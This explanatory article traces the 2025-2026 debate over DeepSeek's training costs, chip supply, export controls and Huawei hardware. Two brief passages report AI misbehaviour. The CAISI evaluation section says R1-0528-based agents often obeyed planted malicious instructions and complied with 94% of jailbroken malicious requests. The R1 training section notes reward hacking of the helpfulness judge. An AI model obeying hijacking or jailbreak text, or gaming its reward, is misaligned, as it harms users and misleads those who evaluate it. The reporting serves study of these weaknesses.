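# How the debate about DeepSeek shifted through 2025 as new evidence emerged

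## January 2025: what R1 was said to prove

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The hedge fund High-Flyer launched it in 2023 and funds it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before answering. On tests of mathematics, code and logic, R1 came close to o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced only the previous September. R1 is also open-weight, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters and run it.

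Within days, many commentators had concluded from R1 that a small team with little money and restricted chips could match the leading laboratories. This "lean-lab claim" shaped the debate through the rest of 2025 as new evidence arrived, including reports in August of a failed successor to R1 and DeepSeek's admission in December that it was short of computing power.

### A hedge fund's laboratory

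Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015 to trade using machine learning. The fund bought chips early, and by mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The only other companies in China with as many were four big technology firms. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, Liang said the new DeepSeek laboratory aimed to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area.

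In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis counted only about 150 employees at DeepSeek. Many were fresh graduates. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that any of them could use the training cluster at any time without approval, and few start-ups can offer such access.

### From V3 to R1

Developers train such models in stages. The first stage, pre-training, usually costs the most. It produces a base model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a useful assistant or reasoner. Post-training includes imitating good example answers and may include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries answers and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a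 reward, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference and is a separate expense.

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. For R1, DeepSeek took the V3 base model and gave it different post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages: training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then RL, then fine-tuning on both reasoning and ordinary writing, then more RL aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason during V3's post-training.

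### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek counts training cost in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The V3 report lists three items.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
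| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The hours agree with the other numbers in the report. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, each trillion tokens would take 3.7 days, and all of pre-training would take a little under two months.

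This final-run cost is the rental value of the chips during the runs that produced the released model. DeepSeek noted beside the total that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and hardware purchases.

And it is a figure for V3. The press attached it to R1. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, told readers of Fortune that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but both details come from the V3 report. The January paper on R1 gave no computing figure at all, as Patel and colleagues noticed. Outsiders such as the research group Epoch AI had to estimate one, and DeepSeek published its own only in September. (Patel and colleagues made a smaller slip themselves, as did CSIS, by describing the $5.6 million as pre-training alone. It includes V3's post-training, all $10,000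 of it.)

The number was still striking when correctly labelled. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a note from December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison compared it with the 30.84 million GPU-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. He concluded that less than $6 million was now enough to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available in 2024.

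### Four claims in one

Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on Monday 27 January, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train its models so cheaply, the industry would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Hetzner (2025) brought to a wider public in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. The comparison with the Soviet satellite of 1957 conveys that a rival has arrived, but very little about how. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* gives the fullest statement of the lean-lab claim, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes a narrower and more careful case. Together, the two articles make four separate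 claims.

1. Training was very cheap. The Diplomat wrote of "unprecedented cost efficiency". Brookings made its own argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures proving accurate.
2. DeepSeek did not need the best chips. For The Diplomat, export controls had lost their "stranglehold on AI progress". Brookings went further and argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become efficient, so that the controls might be speeding China up.
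3. DeepSeek would stay level with the frontier. The Diplomat held that no laboratory could now keep a lasting technical lead, and that China "might be in the lead" already.
4. Others with little compute could do the same. The Diplomat expected small companies and middle powers to enter the race with the methods DeepSeek had published.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, training might be cheap for DeepSeek but ruinously expensive for a newcomer, and a lab can catch up with its competitors and then fall behind again.

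### "The figure is false"

Some people did not believe DeepSeek. On 23 January Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the broadcaster CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". The H100 is the full-strength version of the H800, and American rules forbid its sale to China. Wang said this was why DeepSeek could not talk about the chips, but he gave no source. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. According to GoTranscript's transcript, Wang also said that DeepSeek's model was roughly on par with the best American ones, and predicted that chip controls would limit the company from then on.

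A week later, Patel and colleagues published a more careful count. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". Their estimate included about 10,000 H100s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a lower estimate from Patel of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s. Even 10,000 H100s would mean that somebody had broken the export rules. Nvidia, which had sales to protect, called DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant (Saleem, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*).

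So the suspicion of smuggling was not absurd, but it did not disprove the $5.576 million figure, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them. There was also decent evidence that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips, and much of the engineering in the V3 report was meant to hide the delays those links cause. CSIS, crediting the analyst Ben Thompson, took this as a strong sign that DeepSeek had used the chips it named, and judged that the company had not been deceptive about the cost.

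### "The figure is true but covers little"

Gavin Baker, a hedge-fund manager whom McKenna quotes, made the stronger objection. He accepted DeepSeek's arithmetic but pointed to its statement that the figure excluded research costs. Baker wrote that a $6 million run can produce such a model if the laboratory can also use far bigger clusters and has paid for earlier research costing hundreds of millions.

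Patel and colleagues estimated the spending that the famous figure left out. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, about ninety times that figure, and they put the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They compared quoting the training run as the cost of the model to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. One of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text, had taken a team several months of work and chip time before any final training run began.

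These are outside estimates and require as much caution as the number they correct. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and used them for trading, research and inference as well as training, so it would be equally misleading to attribute all or none of the $1.6 billion to V3.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, also accepted the reported cost but denied that it was a surprise. According to Data Center Dynamics, he argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat worse than the leading American models, which accounted for another factor of about two in training cost. A V3 that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before would therefore be exactly on trend. Amodei had a competitor's interest in saying so, and the factor of two was his own rough guess. Still, RAND's *DeepSeek's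 Lesson* (2025) describes a similar but slower decline, with the computing power needed for a fixed performance halving about every eight months.

### Chips bought in time

The RAND commentary, by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, is mainly about chips. The American rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia reduced only the link speed in the H800, so it stayed legal to sell to China until the government closed the gap in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on hardware from that period, and High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s before the rules existed. Lin and Heim argued that if the first rules had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. V3 was therefore good evidence that a laboratory can do without the very best chips, but it provided almost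 none about how a laboratory would fare with poor ones.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), another think-tank piece from that week, based a forecast on the same point. It said the controls "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite" and would hurt more as Chinese stockpiles aged and American companies moved to newer chips.

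Liang had said much the same in July 2024, half a year before R1. "Money has never been the problem for us", he told the journalist Lily Yu; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Both points are hard to reconcile with the lean-lab claim, since Liang was saying that DeepSeek was short of chips but not money. In the same interview he estimated that China's best laboratories might need four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, with model design and training methods doubling the requirement and the use of data doubling it again. Both camps quoted the interview. The Diplomat used Liang's line that the advantages of closed models are temporary, and defenders of export controls used his line about chips.

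Lin and Heim disputed the Brookings argument that scarcity breeds invention. If it did, they argued, start-ups with little compute would lead the field, and such start-ups do not. CSIS added that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the export controls existed. But CSIS also granted that the H800's limits steered DeepSeek towards particular kinds of efficiency. This partly supports the Brookings argument, though it is a much weaker claim than that the controls helped.

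### Level for how long, and open to whom

Even officials who worried about China did not say it had caught up. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, rated R1 as comparable to the four-month-old o1 and put the American lead at three to six months. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said the catch-up was fast because training models to reason by RL was new and the early gains were large and cheap. They expected leaders' results to take longer to imitate as companies learned to put more compute into the method. OpenAI had by then shown results from o3 that were well ahead of both o1 and R1.

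DeepSeek was an odd example for laboratories with little compute to follow, because by Chinese standards it had a great deal. But its openness made imitation easier. DeepSeek had fine-tuned smaller models on some 800,000 samples, and they learned to reason from R1's outputs. Anyone could now do the same, and OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of having done something similar with OpenAI's models. Yasir Atalan, who rejected the Sputnik comparison in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, expected small companies to copy DeepSeek's low-cost methods for cheap and specialised applications. The Foundation for American Innovation, which firmly supported export controls, predicted hundreds if not thousands of new open models at the level of the 2024 frontier. The sceptics largely conceded that 2024's capabilities would spread to laboratories with modest means, but they doubted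 that such laboratories could reach the next frontier.

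## August 2025: the missing R2, Huawei's chips and V3.1

DeepSeek's next reasoning model after R1, which the press called R2, was the natural test of the lean-lab claim. DeepSeek reportedly hoped to release it in May 2025, but it had not appeared by the end of July. Two sets of leaks both attributed the delay largely to chips.

### Two explanations for a late model

The technology news site The Information published the first in late June. As TechNode (2025) summarised it, Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance after months of work, and a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips was holding the model back. Washington had required a licence for H20 exports since April. The shortage also affected R1, because many customers ran it on H20s. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* added that DeepSeek had tuned its models heavily for Nvidia hardware,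 and that cloud providers did not think Chinese chips could match Nvidia's.

(TechNode and Tom's Hardware also wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Hopper chips, apparently confusing the January estimate of its whole stock with the size of a training run.)

The Financial Times published the second explanation on 14 August. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek, after R1, to replace Nvidia's chips with Ascend, AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2 on them. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference, according to insideHPC's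 *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges* also attributes the delay to data labelling, which was taking longer than planned.

### Three anonymous sources

Nearly all the coverage of the failed run traces back to those three people. SiliconANGLE mistakenly attributed their account to Reuters, which made the story look more widely confirmed than it was.

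*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) offers some separate support. Published on 3 July, it mentioned rumours of a delayed R2. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, later wrote that the article had blamed Huawei's chips for the delay six weeks before the Financial Times did. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a July article for Epoch AI, noted social media posts claiming the opposite, that DeepSeek had trained R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but said that nobody had confirmed them.

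Tom's Hardware noted in June that DeepSeek had not commented on a release date for R2, and the models the company later released were called V3.1, V3.2 and V4. So R2 was late only relative to a deadline that insiders described. The leaks also don't show which stage of training failed. R2 might have reused an existing base model, as R1 did, or needed a new one, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether DeepSeek had finished pre-training R2.

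If the account is right, it weakens the claim that DeepSeek did not need the best chips. Lin and Heim had objected in January that V3 was almost no evidence of how a laboratory would fare with poor chips, and the account describes DeepSeek trying to use such chips and failing. But Ascend chips are not especially slow. According to Blablová and Rahman, DeepSeek's own tests put the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip, at about 60% of the H100's performance. On paper, the H20 is much further behind the H100. Ascend's problem was getting thousands of chips to work together.

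### Why training is harder than inference

Inference tolerates hardware failures because a company puts a complete copy of the model on each server or group of linked chips, and each copy answers its own requests. If a machine fails, the other copies carry on. Inference speed often depends on how fast the chips can read the model from memory. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, explains that Huawei's chips are more competitive at reading from memory than at heavy calculation.

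A pre-training run has no such independent parts. It repeats one cycle many thousands of times:

1. The software divides a batch of text, and the model itself, among thousands of chips.
2. The chips predict each next token and measure the error.
3. They work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.
4. They exchange and combine their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update.
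5. The next cycle begins.

Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips lagged behind Nvidia's in connections, stability and software, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Slow connections do the most harm in step 4, because chips can't compute while they wait for data. Blablová and Rahman put the speed of the standard link used with the 910C at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with up to 900 for Nvidia's NVLink. Huawei had built a faster network for its new 384-chip systems, but it had less than half of NVLink's capacity. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time when the institute's engineers trained a later DeepSeek model on 910Cs.

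Stability matters because one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others. Engineers regularly save the model's state so they can restart from the last good copy, but each restart loses time. Failures also become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each chip breaks down once every 2,000 days on average, a cluster of 2,000 chips will have about one breakdown a day.

Software is a problem because every operation in the model needs a small program, called a kernel, written for the chip that will run it. Nvidia has refined its software, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often call it unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Training also requires kernels that inference never uses, since step 3 runs each operation in reverse. In the Shenzhen engineers' measurements, the reverse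 pass of DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, took more time than any other single computation. It accounted for 16.9% of computing time and left the chips' arithmetic units mostly idle.

All this makes the leaked account believable. Three weeks earlier, Blablová and Rahman had written that such problems made large training runs on Chinese chips costly, though not impossible, and that many Chinese teams already used Ascend for inference and saved their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek reportedly ended up doing the same, but SemiAnalysis wrote that Western hardware still handled most of its inference. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time".

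### V3.1 instead of R2

On 21 August, a week after the Financial Times story, DeepSeek released V3.1. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) presented it as a competitor to OpenAI's newest model. V3.1 does the work of both V3 and R1, with a thinking mode that reasons at length before answering and a non-thinking mode that answers directly. Users switch between the two with a "deep thinking" button (Daily Sabah, *China's DeepSeek unveils upgraded AI model with domestic chip support*).

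V3.1 extends V3 and has the same number of parameters. DeepSeek's model card describes two phases of further training on long texts. The first, on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, used 630 billion tokens, ten times as many as the same phase for V3. The second, on texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, used 209 billion, 3.3 times as many as for V3. Together, the two phases used less than 6% as many tokens as V3's pre-training, which used 14.8 trillion. A laboratory short of chips might well choose to improve an old base model this way, but so might a laboratory that had plenty of chips and was still working on its next model.

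The extra training helped DeepSeek keep making progress without an R2. EEFocus, a Chinese electronics site, reported that V3.1 beat R1-0528, the May update of R1, by a large margin on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects.

A remark about number formats caught the attention of people who follow chips. DeepSeek wrote on the Chinese platform WeChat that V3.1 used a format called UE8M0 FP8, which suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", but it did not name the chips or their maker. FP8 stores a number in eight bits instead of the more usual sixteen, which saves memory and time. Eight bits cannot cover a wide range of values, so the software gives each group of numbers a shared scale factor. UE8M0 is a format for those scale factors that allows only powers of two.

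The Ascend 910C had no built-in support for FP8, as The Decoder pointed out, so DeepSeek was preparing for hardware that was not yet on the market. Fortune's headline described V3.1 as "optimized for Chinese chips", which did not mean that DeepSeek had trained it on them. A number format can make a model easier to run on a chip, but it is not evidence of which chips were used to train the model.

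### An American government evaluation

Whether V3.1 really rivalled GPT-5 was soon put to a test, by an interested party. On 30 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

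- **Capability.** The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost of use.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Those built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
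- **Jailbreaking.** With a common technique for getting round safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and it evaluated DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered it to. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI therefore had good reason to prefer tests on which DeepSeek did badly, and outsiders cannot rerun the private ones. Because CAISI chose the mix of tests, the size of the capability gap is more doubtful than the finding that DeepSeek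 was behind. The jailbreaking result is easier to check, because anyone can download R1-0528 and try to jailbreak it.

The capability result matters most for the lean-lab claim. In January The Diplomat had suggested that China might already be in the lead, but by September DeepSeek's best model was clearly behind in software engineering, one of the main commercial uses of AI. The cost result concerns the price of using a finished model, so it neither confirms nor refutes the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. But it undercuts the popular impression that a DeepSeek model was always the cheapest way to get a job done.

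### Which chips trained V4?

The question of chips came up again with V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. Shortly before, an unnamed American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the export rules barred it from buying. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays the allegation and also reports that DeepSeek had let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or its American rival AMD, prepare their hardware for V4.

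Smuggling on that scale was possible. Blablová and Rahman thought that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably reached China through third countries or illicit channels. But the allegation, like Wang's claim in January 2025, came without a source others could check, and this time the accuser was the government that enforces the rules. If the allegation is true, V4 is not evidence that a laboratory can keep up using only the chips it can legally buy.

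Huawei announced that its new Ascend 950 systems would support V4, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the model's training. These reports do not contradict the American official's, since DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and done part of the post-training on Ascend. Much of modern post-training resembles inference, because in RL the chips spend most of their time generating trial answers, which separate copies of the model can do independently. Cunningham examined a leaked transcript in which Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. He concluded that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but that nothing showed Huawei's chips had pre-trained V4.

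A more specific claim came in June 2026, when Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro, the largest version of V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The chip count came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The partners were Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, and DeepSeek was not listed among them. The team had further trained a model that DeepSeek had already finished.

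*SLAI T-Rex*, which one of those partners published in July, probably describes the same project. The engineers specialised V4 in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. They trained it first on more text from the field and then on about 10,000 worked examples, and V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The software they started from used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical capacity for useful calculation, and they raised this to 34.22%. The chips updated every parameter of a very large model, but this was a small job compared with pre-training, which takes trillions of tokens and can occupy a far larger cluster for weeks.

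The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from another company. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, also a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever returning to an earlier saved state. Cunningham found the account technically feasible and consistent but could not verify it independently. He ranked the model below the leading ones. Gupta's prediction that success was a "matter of time" has held up well, since Meituan says it did about a year later what DeepSeek reportedly failed to do in 2025.

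### A plan for V5

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese text carried by Eastmoney specifies pre-training, and no one has shown that DeepSeek ever used Huawei's chips for that stage. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds the chip model and the year. This is still only a plan, and DeepSeek reportedly also planned to train R2 on Ascend.

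Conditions have improved since then. The Ascend 950 supports FP8, the format in which DeepSeek trains its models. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of its core software, including the programs for matrix multiplication and communication between chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) took this as a sign of a lasting partnership. They predicted in October, before the V5 report, that DeepSeek would rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

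Training on Ascend would still be much slower than on Nvidia's chips. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does three to five times as much inference as one of Huawei's newest chips, but eight to ten times as much training. He estimates that a pre-training run the size of the one he assumed for Kimi K3, a large model from DeepSeek's Chinese rival Moonshot, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950s and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

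## September 2025: what the $294,000 paid for

Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 on 17 September 2025. The paper's supplement put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, a figure missing from the January version. That paid only for the post-training that turned V3's base model into R1, though some coverage treated it as the price of a leading model. DeepSeek had reported $5.576 million for V3, about 20 times as much.

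### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3's base model by RL alone, without showing it any worked examples. The questions came from maths, coding and logic, and software could check the answers. The RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

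1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. Software scores each answer. A correct maths answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and code has to pass a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The software compares each score with the group's. It subtracts the average of the 16 scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.
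4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With 12 correct answers, each correct answer would get only +0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, because no answer is better than average.

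GRPO therefore needs a base model that sometimes finds the right answer by itself. According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models did not improve meaningfully on AIME, an American contest for high-school students, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it used larger models.

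GRPO also needs less compute than PPO, the usual method. PPO trains another model, typically about as large as the main one, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's results, so GRPO's main advantages were that it used less compute and was more convenient.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

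To fix this, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model. It collected correct R1-Zero answers to several thousand questions, used V3 and human annotators to rewrite the answers in a more natural style, and trained the base model to imitate them. The resulting model followed instructions better but scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then used this model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3's base model on all of these examples. A final round of RL produced R1, which scored 79.8%.

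So R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at contest maths. The later stages did more for general usefulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers from different models, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 87.6%.

DeepSeek limited RL for helpfulness to the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because another model had to judge helpfulness and R1 could learn to exploit that model's flaws with longer training. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on coding problems fell.

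### Adding up the bill

DeepSeek also revised its January paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, to include the GPU-hours used to calculate the total. The dollar figures assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the same as the figures for V3.

| Item | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not specified | 5,000 | $10,000 |
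| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A Reuters story on CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, reported that DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips, as did TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. But 80 hours on 512 chips cost only $82,000. More than two thirds of the $294,000 was spent on R1-Zero, which counts toward R1's cost because R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero's answers.

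The full cost of R1 also includes the cost of V3, the base model it was built on. Together they cost $5.87 million, of which the R1 stages account for 5%. Fortune's January statement that R1 had cost under $6 million was therefore correct, though only by coincidence.

### Why Epoch expected a million dollars

In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's training had cost about $1 million on top of V3. DeepSeek had not yet published the number of questions and answers in each step, so Epoch borrowed them from the company's earlier work and warned that they were the biggest source of uncertainty. They were indeed far off for R1-Zero:

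| | Epoch's assumption | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost per answer | about 0.2 cents | about 3.8 cents |

R1-Zero produced about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch assumed, at about a fifth of the estimated cost, so each answer cost about 20 times as much as Epoch expected.

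Longer answers may be part of the reason. Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768, and twice that after step 8,200. But even if every answer had reached the limit, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch assumed. Since the cost was a fifth of Epoch's estimate, each token must have cost at least twice what Epoch expected.

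The chips may also have worked much less efficiently than in pre-training. Epoch calculated that V3's pre-training had used about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity, and assumed a similar rate for RL. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about 1% for its RL. RL can waste time because the model writes its answers one token at a time, the longest answers hold up the others, and checking answers by running code is slow. DeepSeek described measures to reduce the last two delays, which suggests that they mattered.

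Epoch had also estimated that RL would have to run at about 5% of capacity to cost as much as pre-training, which it judged unrealistic. That judgement now looks doubtful, but RL was still cheap because DeepSeek needed so few answers.

### What the bill leaves out

Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 covers only the final training run and excludes staff, hardware and experiments. DeepSeek described several of the excluded experiments. It used A100 chips to test its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to the full-sized one. Its attempts with the 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models failed. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, and tried Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had worked for the Go program AlphaGo. Neither worked well enough to keep.

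DeepSeek has not disclosed the cost of its experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three other companies' research spending on computing went to training the models they released. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed this spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training each company's released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

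| Company | Research spending on computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share fell within this range, final runs costing $5.87 million would imply between $26 million and $61 million of research computing. This is only an illustration, because the percentages cover about a year's models at each company and have wide error margins. For example, one MiniMax video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. But the estimates support Gavin Baker's objection from January that a cheap final run depends on a lot of expensive research.

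Imitators need to do less of that research. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. DeepSeek had published its method and its failures, and V3 was free to download, so a laboratory that wanted to repeat R1's post-training could hope to pay closer to $294,000 than to the full cost of DeepSeek's research.

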